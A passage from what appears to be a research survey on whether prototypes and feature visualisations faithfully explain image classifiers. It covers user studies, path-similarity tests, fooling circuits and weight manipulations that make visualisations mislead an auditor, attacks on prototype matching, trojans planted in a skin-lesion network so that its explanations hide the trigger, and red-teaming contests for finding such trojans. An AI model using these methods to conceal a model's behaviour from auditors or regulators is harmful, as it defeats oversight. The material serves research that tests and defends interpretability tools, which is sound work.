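People understood the features of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people understood its features. Features were easier to understand in networks where they activated in small, well-defined areas. Participants saw the synthetic MACO image together with photographs and maps, so the scores do not show how much that image contributed.

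Confidence was an unreliable guide to understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2, yet it had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. Borowski and colleagues' participants were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. Confidence ratings alone would have correctly ranked photographs above synthetic images, but would have wrongly put DINOv2 first among the networks.

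### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their participants' answers so that others could develop an automatic substitute for human tests.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) proposes a method that, as Colin and colleagues describe it, replaces people's choices with a computed measure of how similar two images look. Its scores correlate well with the human results, and *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a page of charts for the project, shows that they reproduce the 2023 ranking of the networks. The scores also suggest that networks differ mainly in how many of their units are very hard to interpret,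 which Colin and colleagues link to superposition.

The automatic score imitates the original task, so it probably shares that task's weaknesses. A program that compares a new photograph with both sets of images can succeed by elimination, as a person can. The score's match with the 2023 ranking is also weaker evidence that the score is valid if the different baselines distorted that ranking.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead calculates how clearly a set of example images shares a common theme. The researchers also checked this measure against human judgements. A clear theme makes an explanation easier to understand, but people may still predict wrongly from it, as with the dogs on lawns.

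### From units to decisions

Someone who can perfectly predict one unit's activation may still be unable to predict the network's answer. Suppose covering a fish's fins lowers the goldfish logit from 9 to 7. The network still answers "goldfish" if the highest logit among the other classes is 6, but not if it is 8, so predicting the answer requires knowing about the other classes too. Prototypes of whole classes are more directly related to the network's decision than prototypes of hidden units, but in the covering test on class logits, participants judged only which copy of a photograph had the higher logit, not which label the network gave.

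The photographs in these experiments are prototypes selected by the network's own activations, and the results are the best evidence that selected prototypes help people predict a network. The pilot study of MMD-critic instead tested whether people understood a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo asked people which group of images a new image belonged to, and the correct answer depended on the groups in the data, not on a classifier's output. Their results favoured showing criticisms along with prototypes. Similarly, Borowski and colleagues found that, for single units, accuracy tended to rise when people saw weakly exciting images as well as strongly exciting ones, though elimination may account for part of that gain.

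Part-prototype networks allow a more direct test, because the network uses its prototypes in every decision. HIVE, a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, showed people a network's predictions and explanations and asked them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions. People also rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the network had matched it to, and their ratings often differed from the network's.

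Participants in the HIVE task see what the network predicted and judge whether it is correct, so the task does not test forward simulation. It is closer to how a doctor or birdwatcher would use such a network. An explanation could be faithful and still fail this test if it accurately showed a bad match that the participant did not recognise as bad. But the differences in similarity ratings suggest that people would also struggle to predict which patches the network will match.

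In 2023, Davoodi and colleagues criticised the design of earlier studies and separated three questions: whether people understand a prototype by itself, whether they see its resemblance to the matched region, and whether they can follow the decision. A prototype can be clear even when its matches are not. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues found an example in a ProtoPNet with 97.0% accuracy on 30 varied classes. One of its snowmobile prototypes showed the skis, but in test photographs it matched wheels, tracks and even the whole vehicle.

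They also found a good deal of repetition among the prototypes. In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck, so a viewer learned less from them than their number suggests. ProtoTree had far fewer prototypes and less repetition, but because its classes share prototypes, the first ones on the path to a decision often had little to do with the bird being classified. In Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' user study, people did not consider many of the prototypes useful. Even a favourable opinion of the pictures would not have shown that people could predict the network, given how confident people were about DINOv2.

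## Stress tests of whether prototypes reflect the model

A prototype may fail to help people predict a network's behaviour because they have trouble understanding the prototype or because it misrepresents the network. To look for misrepresentation, researchers either build cases in which the prototype doesn't match the network's behaviour or measure how much the two already differ.

### Networks built to mislead

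In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture it produces for a unit without changing how the unit responds to relevant test data. They added a "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet to show that activation maximisation is unreliable in this sense.

Suppose the network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. The manipulator wants a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a donut as its prototype. For this, the circuit needs a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of activation maximisation. The remaining units compute

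B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant larger than D or F ever becomes, say 100. If a photograph gives D = 3 and F = 8, then E = 1, B = 0 and C = 8, so A has the same value as the feather unit. During a search for a prototype, E = 0, so C is 0 and A has the same value as the donut unit. The gradient then comes only from the donut side, and the search draws a donut.

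Geirhos and colleagues trained E to distinguish photographs from images saved at various stages of the search, and it classified 99.49% of new examples correctly. They then gave every class in GoogLeNet such a circuit, so that each class had the prototype of a different class. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. When they replaced the donut unit with a hand-made filter, the search produced the Mona Lisa.

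Their other method, which needs no classifier, added a hidden filter to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50. Each filter had a threshold just high enough to keep it inactive on natural images. Optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the search for an optimised image crosses the threshold, and the hidden filter then directs the rest of the search. All 512 units ended up with nearly the same optimised image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

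*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a manipulation that only retrains the network's weights, so looking for added units would not reveal it. One term of the loss sets the gradient of the chosen feature at points sampled from a "tunnel" in the space of images, to redirect the search. The other penalises changes in the activations of the whole layer, with extra weight on the chosen feature if necessary, because retraining disturbs that feature most.

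Selected prototypes can be manipulated too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, if the hidden filter's threshold were lowered so that it also reacted to the strongest few per cent of photographs, different photographs would rank highest for the unit. They also cite a 2024 study in which Nanfack and colleagues changed a unit's top photographs without changing its optimised image.

### What a manipulated network proves about an ordinary one

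These networks prove that a prototype does not determine how a network responds to photographs. An outside auditor therefore cannot safely rely on prototypes alone. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. A donut under the label "feather" would reveal the manipulation, but the start-up could choose a more plausible picture. For example, a goldfish detector that depended on water could have a prototype showing scales and fins.

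A developer who has trained a network in the usual way needs to know how often such training produces a misleading prototype. They can't learn this from a network that someone built to mislead.

However, the manipulations depend on two facts about ordinary networks. A small classifier can recognise an optimised image at almost any stage of the search, and the finished image activates units far more strongly than photographs do. Both facts suggest that the search passes through images unlike any in the training data. Training adjusts a network's responses to photographs, and its responses to other images are a by-product. Those responses might still reflect what the network learned from photographs, but training doesn't guarantee it. The gap that a manipulator exploits therefore already exists in an ordinary network, and finding out whether that network's prototypes are misleading requires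 measuring the network itself.

### Path similarity

Geirhos and colleagues made such a measurement on an unmanipulated GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a prototype shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They calculated path similarity for each layer as follows.

1. Record the layer's activations for a prototype and for a photograph of the same class.
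2. Rank the activations from lowest to highest for each image and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.
3. Average the correlation over many such pairs to get r_P.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one class, to get r_S, and for pairs from different classes, to get r_D.
5. Rescale the result as (r_P − r_D)/(r_S − r_D).

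A prototype scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as closely as photographs of other classes do. For example, if r_S is 0.50 and r_D is 0.40, a prototype with an r_P of 0.42 scores 0.2.

Geirhos and colleagues used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten prototypes for each of ten classes. The similarity scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a cat photograph had about as much in common with a picture of an aeroplane or a pizza as with the network's cat prototype. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, and suggest this may be one reason photographs helped Borowski and colleagues' participants more than synthetic images did.

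The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. Photographs of a class share surroundings as well as objects, and some of the units they activate in common respond to lawns or water. Olah and colleagues wanted prototypes to leave out things that only appear alongside the object. A prototype that left them out would score lower as a result, though probably not as low as 0. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a prototype may differ from photographs in its simplest features, such as edges, but they expect agreement in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

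A high score would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, and note that the photographs that activate a unit most would pass automatically because they are natural images. But if those photographs all show dogs on lawns, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog or the lawn. Similarity in the late layers doesn't make an image readable either, since Feather and colleagues' metamers match a photograph's late activations almost exactly but look like noise.

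### What the proof assumes and rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of activation maximisation could be guaranteed to work. In their proof, a viewer sees the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, knows both activations, and has to predict the activation for every other input. The viewer may use any rule to make these predictions.

A viewer who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For example, suppose a unit responds only to brightness, and its activation is 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one. The activation might still be 0 at mid-grey and rise to 1 after that, or it might already reach 1 at mid-grey and stay there. The viewer sees the same two pictures in both cases,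 so any prediction for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The viewer also cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or to the maximum.

Knowing that the network has been trained does not help. In the proof, a network counts as trained if it is the best fit to some possible dataset, and such a dataset exists for both versions of the brightness unit. Knowing that the activation only rises as the inputs increase does not help either. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. The guarantee holds for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number. A viewer who knows that an activation changes slowly enough from one input to the next may also be able to tell whether it is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

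A prototype can fail to reflect even a linear classifier with several inputs. When every pixel must stay between black and white, the highest-scoring image usually makes each pixel fully black or fully white, which shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation may help. With a penalty on extreme pixel values, the prototype of the made-up half-and-half classifier contained the sizes of the weights, but it was mostly noise, so a person would still have learned little from it.

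The proof uses a worst-case standard. Viewers must be guaranteed to be right about every possible input, including ones that never occur in practice, for every network in the category. The proof therefore doesn't show how well viewers do with typical networks and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does.

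This is why the proof is compatible with the user studies. Borowski and colleagues' participants could use synthetic images to choose between two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range, which is much easier than predicting its activation for any input. The proof implies that the same reasoning would fail for other possible units with the same synthetic images. The participants may have succeeded because such units are rare in practice, but they could not check this from the images.

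If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which people's prediction accuracy was already known. They started the search from photographs that activate each unit strongly and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. People's predictions were more accurate for units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps (correlation −0.36). The correlation weakened when the measure included all 512 steps, so Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

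### Tagade and Rumbelow's reply

The low path similarity came from one way of making prototypes, and Tagade and Rumbelow replied with another. They made natural activations part of the definition. For them, a prototype of class c is an input that raises the logit of c as far as possible while keeping the network's internal activations close to those of natural inputs. To make this exact, they average the activations of photographs of the class in each layer l, which gives Ā_l, and require that

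Spearman(Ā_l, prototype) ≥ Spearman(Ā_l, photograph)

for every layer and every photograph of the class. The prototype must therefore be more typical of the class than any real example. A second condition uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between activations. The prototype's total distance from the average, over all layers, must be no greater than a photograph's. This takes account of the size of the activations, which the Spearman correlation ignores.

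They generate a prototype in these steps.

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
2. Randomly rescale, rotate and shift the image.
3. Calculate a loss that combines the negative of the class's logit with a smoothness penalty.
4. Adjust the pixels to lower this loss, and return to step 2, for 512 steps in all.

Unlike Olah and colleagues, they adjust pixels directly instead of wave patterns, because they found that wave patterns led to images unrepresentative of the class. They also make much larger random changes, rescaling the image by up to 30%, rotating it by up to 180 degrees and shifting it by up to half its width or height.

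The test used 11 random classes, with 100 photographs of each to calculate the class averages. The first three rows of the table give the mean Spearman correlation with the class average over all layers.

| | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where the prototype meets the Spearman condition | 38 of 67 (57%) | 147 of 224 (66%) |
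| Layers where the prototype is closer by L1 distance | 55 of 67 (82%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |

For comparison, Tagade and Rumbelow made three prototypes with Olah and colleagues' method. These had much lower correlations, from 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute to 0.33 for a mosquito net, while Tagade and Rumbelow's own prototypes of those two classes reached 0.53 and 0.61. The results show that activation maximisation does not have to produce unnatural activations.

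The measurements are weaker evidence that the prototypes meet Tagade and Rumbelow's own definition, which requires the Spearman condition to hold in every layer. It held in only 57% of ResNet-18's layers. The measurements also compare the prototype's score with the photographs' average score, which is easier to beat than the score of every photograph.

Path similarity is also not an independent check on these prototypes, because Tagade and Rumbelow used it to choose the random changes. They tried 125 combinations of rescaling, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest path similarity. The tuning carried over to 11 other classes and to GoogLeNet, so they had not merely fitted it to one image. Even so, path similarity is a poor test of whether the prototypes are faithful in other ways.

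Comparing prototypes with an average causes another problem. Suppose half the photographs of a class activate only one unit and the other half activate only another, so that the average is (0.5, 0.5). A prototype that half-activates both units matches this average better than any photograph does, even though no photograph activates both. Geirhos and colleagues compared prototypes with individual photographs, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

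The correlations for photographs of the same class and photographs of other classes are also close in most layers, separating clearly only near the end of the network. A good score in an earlier layer may therefore show that the prototype resembles photographs in general, without showing much about its class.

### The gown and mortarboard predictions

Tagade and Rumbelow's predictions are a more direct test, since they concern the network's answers. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" showed a prominent light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. They collected 100 photographs of people in gowns from the internet, 50 of lighter-skinned people and 50 of darker-skinned people, keeping image quality, setting and size roughly equal. The network's accuracy was 72.5% for the lighter-skinned group and 60% for the darker-skinned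 group, and its average probability for "academic gown" was 0.62 and 0.54 respectively.

The difference is in the predicted direction but is not statistically significant. With 50 photographs per group, a gap this large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the network treated both groups equally. The figures also contain an error, because 72.5% of 50 is 36.25 photographs. A group of 40, for example, could produce 72.5%, but a smaller group would make the evidence weaker.

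Tagade and Rumbelow report that lighter-skinned people are over-represented in the ImageNet training photographs. That makes the bias more plausible, but someone who knew this could have made the same prediction without a prototype.

The mortarboard prediction had clearer support. Accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower when a face was in the picture, although Tagade and Rumbelow had made sure that no gown was visible. The average probability for "academic gown" also rose from 0.05 to 0.25, so the network was making the mistake they had predicted. They do not report how many photographs they used. Two predictions that they chose themselves are also not enough to show how often prototypes lead to correct predictions. A stronger test would fix a list of predictions for many classes in advance and count the failures too.

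Tagade and Rumbelow also respond to the proof. They argue that every evaluation has the same weakness, because two models with identical results on a test set may still differ on some future input. They therefore recommend prototypes as a complement to test sets. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty about every input. But if the photographs in a test set are a random sample of those the model will be given, we can calculate a limit on how far its average accuracy on new photographs is likely to differ from its accuracy on the test set. A prototype doesn't allow this calculation, because it is a single image with a very high logit, not a random sample.

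They leave the problem of fooling circuits to future work. A classifier trained to recognise older prototypes might not recognise theirs, but a manipulator who knew the new method could train one that does. Path similarity would offer some protection. If the prototype for the feather class were a donut, its activations in the middle layers would probably resemble those of donut photographs more than those of feather photographs. A more careful manipulator could choose a misleading picture of feathers, and this would be harder to detect with path similarity.

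### Attacks on the match between an image and a prototype

Networks that use prototypes in every decision seem safer from this kind of deception, because the prototypes are part of the computation. An attacker can still change which prototypes an image matches. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, did this to Li and colleagues' autoencoder network, which compares whole handwritten digits with 15 stored prototypes. Using projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.3, they searched for an image that keeps its label y and has a high value of

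D(x, y) − λR(x, y)

where D is the average distance to the prototypes of the correct digit, R is the average distance to all the others, and λ sets the balance between them. Further terms penalise a change of label and very large distances.

The attack moved one handwritten 2 from a distance of 0.23 from a prototype of a 2 to a distance of 1.29. The nearest prototype was then a 0, at 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2. Across the test set, the attacked digits were about as far from the prototypes of their own class as from those of the nearest wrong class.

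The label can stay the same because each digit's score depends on all 15 distances, and many small changes in them can cancel out. The full list of distances and weights still accounts exactly for the answer. A person would naturally shorten this to "the image is a 2 because it looks most like this stored 2", and that explanation fails.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar result in a different type of self-explaining network that describes each image by 12 learned concepts. They changed an image of a 9 so that its concept values were close to those of a 2, and the network still classified it as a 9. They attribute both results to the networks' first stage, which turns pixels into distances or concepts. Neither design protects this stage against small changes to the image.

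ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with stored patches, has the same weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that its explanations make sense only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. In the experiment that moved a match from a bird's head to its stomach, they searched for a perturbation that maximises

(average similarity at the new position) − (average similarity at the original position)

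with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255. They added noise only to the parts of the photograph that mattered for the two similarities. In an example with a visible head, the match to the stomach ended up stronger than the original match to the head had been. The network can therefore find a strong similarity where a person sees none.

Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment shows the opposite failure, in which the network treats patches that look alike to people as different. They compressed the training photographs of half the species to 20% quality, which made both the training set and the resulting network unusual. But they trained the network in the ordinary way and did not design it to deceive. A hospital could create the same situation by accident if it collected scans of one disease from a clinic with different equipment. The experiment is therefore more informative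 about ordinary networks than a fooling circuit is, although it does not show how common such accidents are.

Accuracy also fell when Hoffmann and colleagues tested the network on uncompressed photographs, which supports their view that the network used the compression traces to make its decisions. They found that adversarial training and data augmentation made ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate. They urge caution based on their results, but do not dispute that prototype networks are generally useful.

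### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) changes the prototypes rather than the images. Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, a part-prototype network based on a vision transformer, to recognise 200 species of bird. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT normally projects its prototypes onto patches of the training images, but they used photographs of cars for this step.

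1. Run the car photographs through the trained network and store the embeddings of their patches.
2. For each bird prototype, find the most similar car patch.
3. Replace the bird prototype with the embedding of that patch.
4. Retrain the last layer, which turns similarity scores into logits for the species.

They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of the network on bird photographs.

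| Transformer | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

In one explanation, the main reason for recognising a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paint.

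Accuracy probably survives because the last layer needs only reference points. Someone who knows a town's distance from enough landmarks can find it on a map, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, similarity scores to enough car patches can locate a bird in embedding space, and retraining the last layer adjusts the weights to the new reference points. The choice of patches still matters somewhat. When Baniecki and Biecek assigned car photographs to species at random and used ProtoViT's normal procedure, CaiT-XXS-24's accuracy was only 74.5%.

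The experiment therefore shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful to people, but it doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless. The car explanations are faithful in a narrow sense, because the network does compare the bird's eye with the embedding of a headlight. But they don't show what the eye and the headlight have in common for the network, and a match between two birds' eyes doesn't show this either. Viewers are less likely to notice that this is missing when both images show birds. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to confirmation bias, and the prototypes from unfamiliar bird species suggest that a less obvious substitution would be hard to detect.

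They also planted trojans in PIP-Net, another part-prototype network, which they had trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. The trigger, a small mark in a corner of the image, made the network give the opposite answer. During retraining, they rewarded the network for giving the marked and unmarked images nearly the same embeddings, so that the explanation would not highlight the mark. In the version based on ConvNeXt, the trigger reversed 91.0% of answers, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. Without the reward for similar embeddings, the trigger worked 97.3% of the time, and the network could display misleading evidence for its new answer.

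Inspecting all of PIP-Net's prototypes would not expose such a trojan, because the images used to illustrate them do not contain the trigger. Some attacks did fail visibly, because the explanation highlighted the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek think that concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on concepts labelled by people, may be safer, but they know of no study that has tried to plant a trojan in one.

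### Limiting how far an embedding can move

Zheng and colleagues had suggested protecting the first stage of these networks either by adversarial training or by limiting how fast its output can change. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, take the second approach. Their network φ turns an image into an embedding and then chooses the class of the nearest prototype. It is Lipschitz continuous around an image x, with constant L, if

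D(φ(x), φ(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every image y, where d is the distance between images and D the distance between embeddings. If the class stays the same for every embedding within a distance ε of φ(x), it must also stay the same for every image within ε/L of x. For example, with L = 2 and a safe distance of 1 between embeddings, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the answer.

To train the network, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image x to obtain a neighbour y, and penalise

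max(0, D(φ(x), φ(y)) − L · d(x, y))

The penalty is zero as long as the embedding moves no further than the limit. This takes less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't search for a damaging perturbation. But without that search, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold in the trained network, since it may hold for random neighbours and fail for the ones an attacker would find.

Khalid and Paaßen tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method on handwritten digits and two collections of colour photographs. Without attacks, accuracy was about 98% on the digits and 70% on the photographs, similar to the ordinary networks they compared. Under attack, combining prototypes with Lipschitz training consistently worked better than using either alone. On digits, the combination failed only when the changes were very large. On photographs, changes that a person would ignore still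 altered its answers, and they consider its robustness unsatisfactory for interpretability. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step and is a weaker attack than projected gradient descent, so the results may overstate the networks' robustness.

They measured whether the labels changed, but not whether the explanations did. In principle, the same limit applies to explanations, because if an embedding moves by at most L · d(x, y), its distance from any prototype cannot change by more than that. This would restrict attacks like Zheng and colleagues', but perhaps not by much. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image by a distance of 8.4. With L = 1, the distance to a prototype could change by up to 8.4, while all the distances in Zheng and colleagues' examples were below 3.2. The two networks may use different scales, so only an experiment could show how much protection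 the training gives.

The limit would not prevent the car substitution, because that changes the prototypes rather than the images. The limit also doesn't ensure that images with similar embeddings look similar to people. Khalid and Paaßen say that user studies are still needed to find out how much interpretability remains when a deep network computes the embeddings.

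## Fault-finding tests of both approaches

A developer who looks for faults in an ordinary network usually can't tell whether the search has worked. If a prototype shows nothing suspicious, the network may have no fault, or the prototype may not show it. Planting a trojan solves this problem because the experimenter knows the trigger and can count how many people identify it. Experimenters can test attacks and prototypes the same way, since both methods start from a class and produce images that raise its logit.

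### Planting the faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, four of each kind in the table, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They did this by altering a small share of the training photographs or their labels, then training the network for two more rounds on the resulting set.

| Kind | What they changed | Example | How often the trigger works |
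|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 photograph in 3,000 and changed the label | A smiley emoji turns any image into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrew 1 photograph in 3,000 in another texture and changed the label | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Changed only the label of about 1 photograph in 1,500, all containing the same object | A fork turns any image into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

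Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image. For example, a green star makes the network classify a photograph as "orangutan" only when the photograph shows a wallet. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic. Casper and colleagues compare the link between forks and cicadas to the link between forks and food that any network learns from ImageNet.

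### Success rates by method

The study compared seven existing methods, four of which are versions of feature visualisation. Two visualise the logit of the trojan's target class, and two visualise the ten hidden units that raise that logit most. In each pair, one version uses Olah and colleagues' wave patterns, and the other uses a CPPN, a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position.

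The other three are attacks. TABOR reconstructs small triggers. An adversarial patch is a square that makes the network give the target answer wherever someone pastes it. A feature-level adversary is also a patch, but an image generator draws it, so it tends to contain recognisable shapes.

Casper and colleagues added two methods of their own. One retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of real images for the ones whose representations in the network are most similar to those of the generated patches.

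Each method produced 100 images for each trojan. People saw the ten with the lowest loss and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people judged each method, and one more group saw the images from all nine methods. The three middle columns each show an average over four trojans.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
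|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of hidden units, wave patterns | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Prototype of the class, wave patterns | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Prototype of hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Prototype of the class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversary | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
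| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The best attack did better than the best prototype overall, but the ranking depends on the kind of trojan. Class prototypes drawn by a CPPN were the best method for patch trojans, while feature-level adversaries were far ahead for natural-feature trojans. With only four trojans of each kind, one unusual trigger can shift these averages a lot. From the CPPN prototypes, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji but only 1% identified the strawberry. That is far below chance, so the strawberry images must have led people to a wrong option.

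The choice of prototype method mattered at least as much as the choice between prototypes and attacks. People did no better with wave patterns than by guessing. Some of the hidden-unit images were plain grey because the software's search had failed, so the scores for this type of image may partly reflect that failure.

As in the perception experiments, the answer options affect the scores. The alternatives to "fork" included a car, a laptop and a refrigerator, so a vague image of prongs would have been enough to identify it, whereas the alternatives to "donut" were all baked goods. TABOR's 27% on style trojans is probably misleading too. Its images looked essentially like noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

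The researchers also replaced the participants with CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest for the wave-pattern prototypes of the class, at 21%, and lowest for the feature-level adversaries, at 6%. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen a method that did not help people and rejected the one that helped them most.

### Attribution methods with the trigger in view

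Attribution methods mark the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. They can reveal a trigger only in an image that already contains it, and a developer looking for an unknown fault does not have such an image. Casper and colleagues nevertheless tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs with patch triggers. They used a ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19, and measured how well the marked areas matched the trigger's true position.

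They used a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the network's answer changes, consistently did better than the baseline, though five other methods did modestly better on average. Methods that synthesise images therefore achieved more with less information, but the two tests are not directly comparable, because one measures the overlap between a map and a patch and the other measures people's choices.

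### The SaTML competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same trojaned network. The first challenge was to beat the 49% that people had scored on the multiple-choice test with all nine methods together, and the evaluators took the same test. Yun and colleagues set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a version of the feature-level adversary with a retrained generator.

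The second challenge used four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. The teams had to name each trigger without a list of options.

| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 of 4 |
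| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, tests words instead of generating images. It maps CLIP's embedding of a word, such as "carrot", to a direction in the network's activations, then uses the gradient to calculate how much a step in that direction would raise the logit for a class, such as "drum". FEUD, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, makes an adversarial patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and redraws it more clearly with a diffusion model.

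"Boxing gloves" is a mistake because nobody planted a link between gloves and punching bags, though the network may well have learned one, since the two often appear together. A search for whatever raises a class's logit finds the ordinary associations of that class as well as its faults.

Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, had the same problem. They found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind the class's stronger natural features. For the competition they replaced the logit with a cosine similarity objective and rewarded differences between the images, but they still saw this tendency in their results. They expect reliable detection to need more images at once and careful tuning of that reward, and they warn that the method may be hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

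The two entries that found all four triggers avoided this problem. TextCAVs ranks words by how much more they affect the trojaned network than they affect an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the trojaned network's predictions with those of a clean one. This comparison filters out associations that both networks share. It would help a developer who suspects tampering and has a clean copy of the network, but not with a fault from the original training data, because a clean copy trained on the same data would probably have the fault too.

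Across both studies, several methods helped people identify the patch and natural-feature triggers, but none worked reliably for style triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be poor at showing styles or that these triggers may be too hard for people to recognise.

### From a patch to a hypothesis

A recognisable patch suggests an explanation that someone can test without any planted fault. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, developed the feature-level attack for this purpose. They search for the change δ to an image generator's internal activations with the lowest

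average of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

where A draws the patch, applies a random change t, such as a blur or rotation, and pastes it into the photograph x at position l. C is the classifier, y is the target class, L is the loss, and R is a penalty on fine noise. The average runs over many photographs, changes and positions, so the patch can't depend on one particular background. It covers a sixteenth of the image.

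Optional terms in the objective disguise the patch by rewarding it for looking realistic and resembling some definite class, and penalising it for resembling the target. Without them, an attack on "fly" might produce a picture of a fly, and the developer would learn nothing new.

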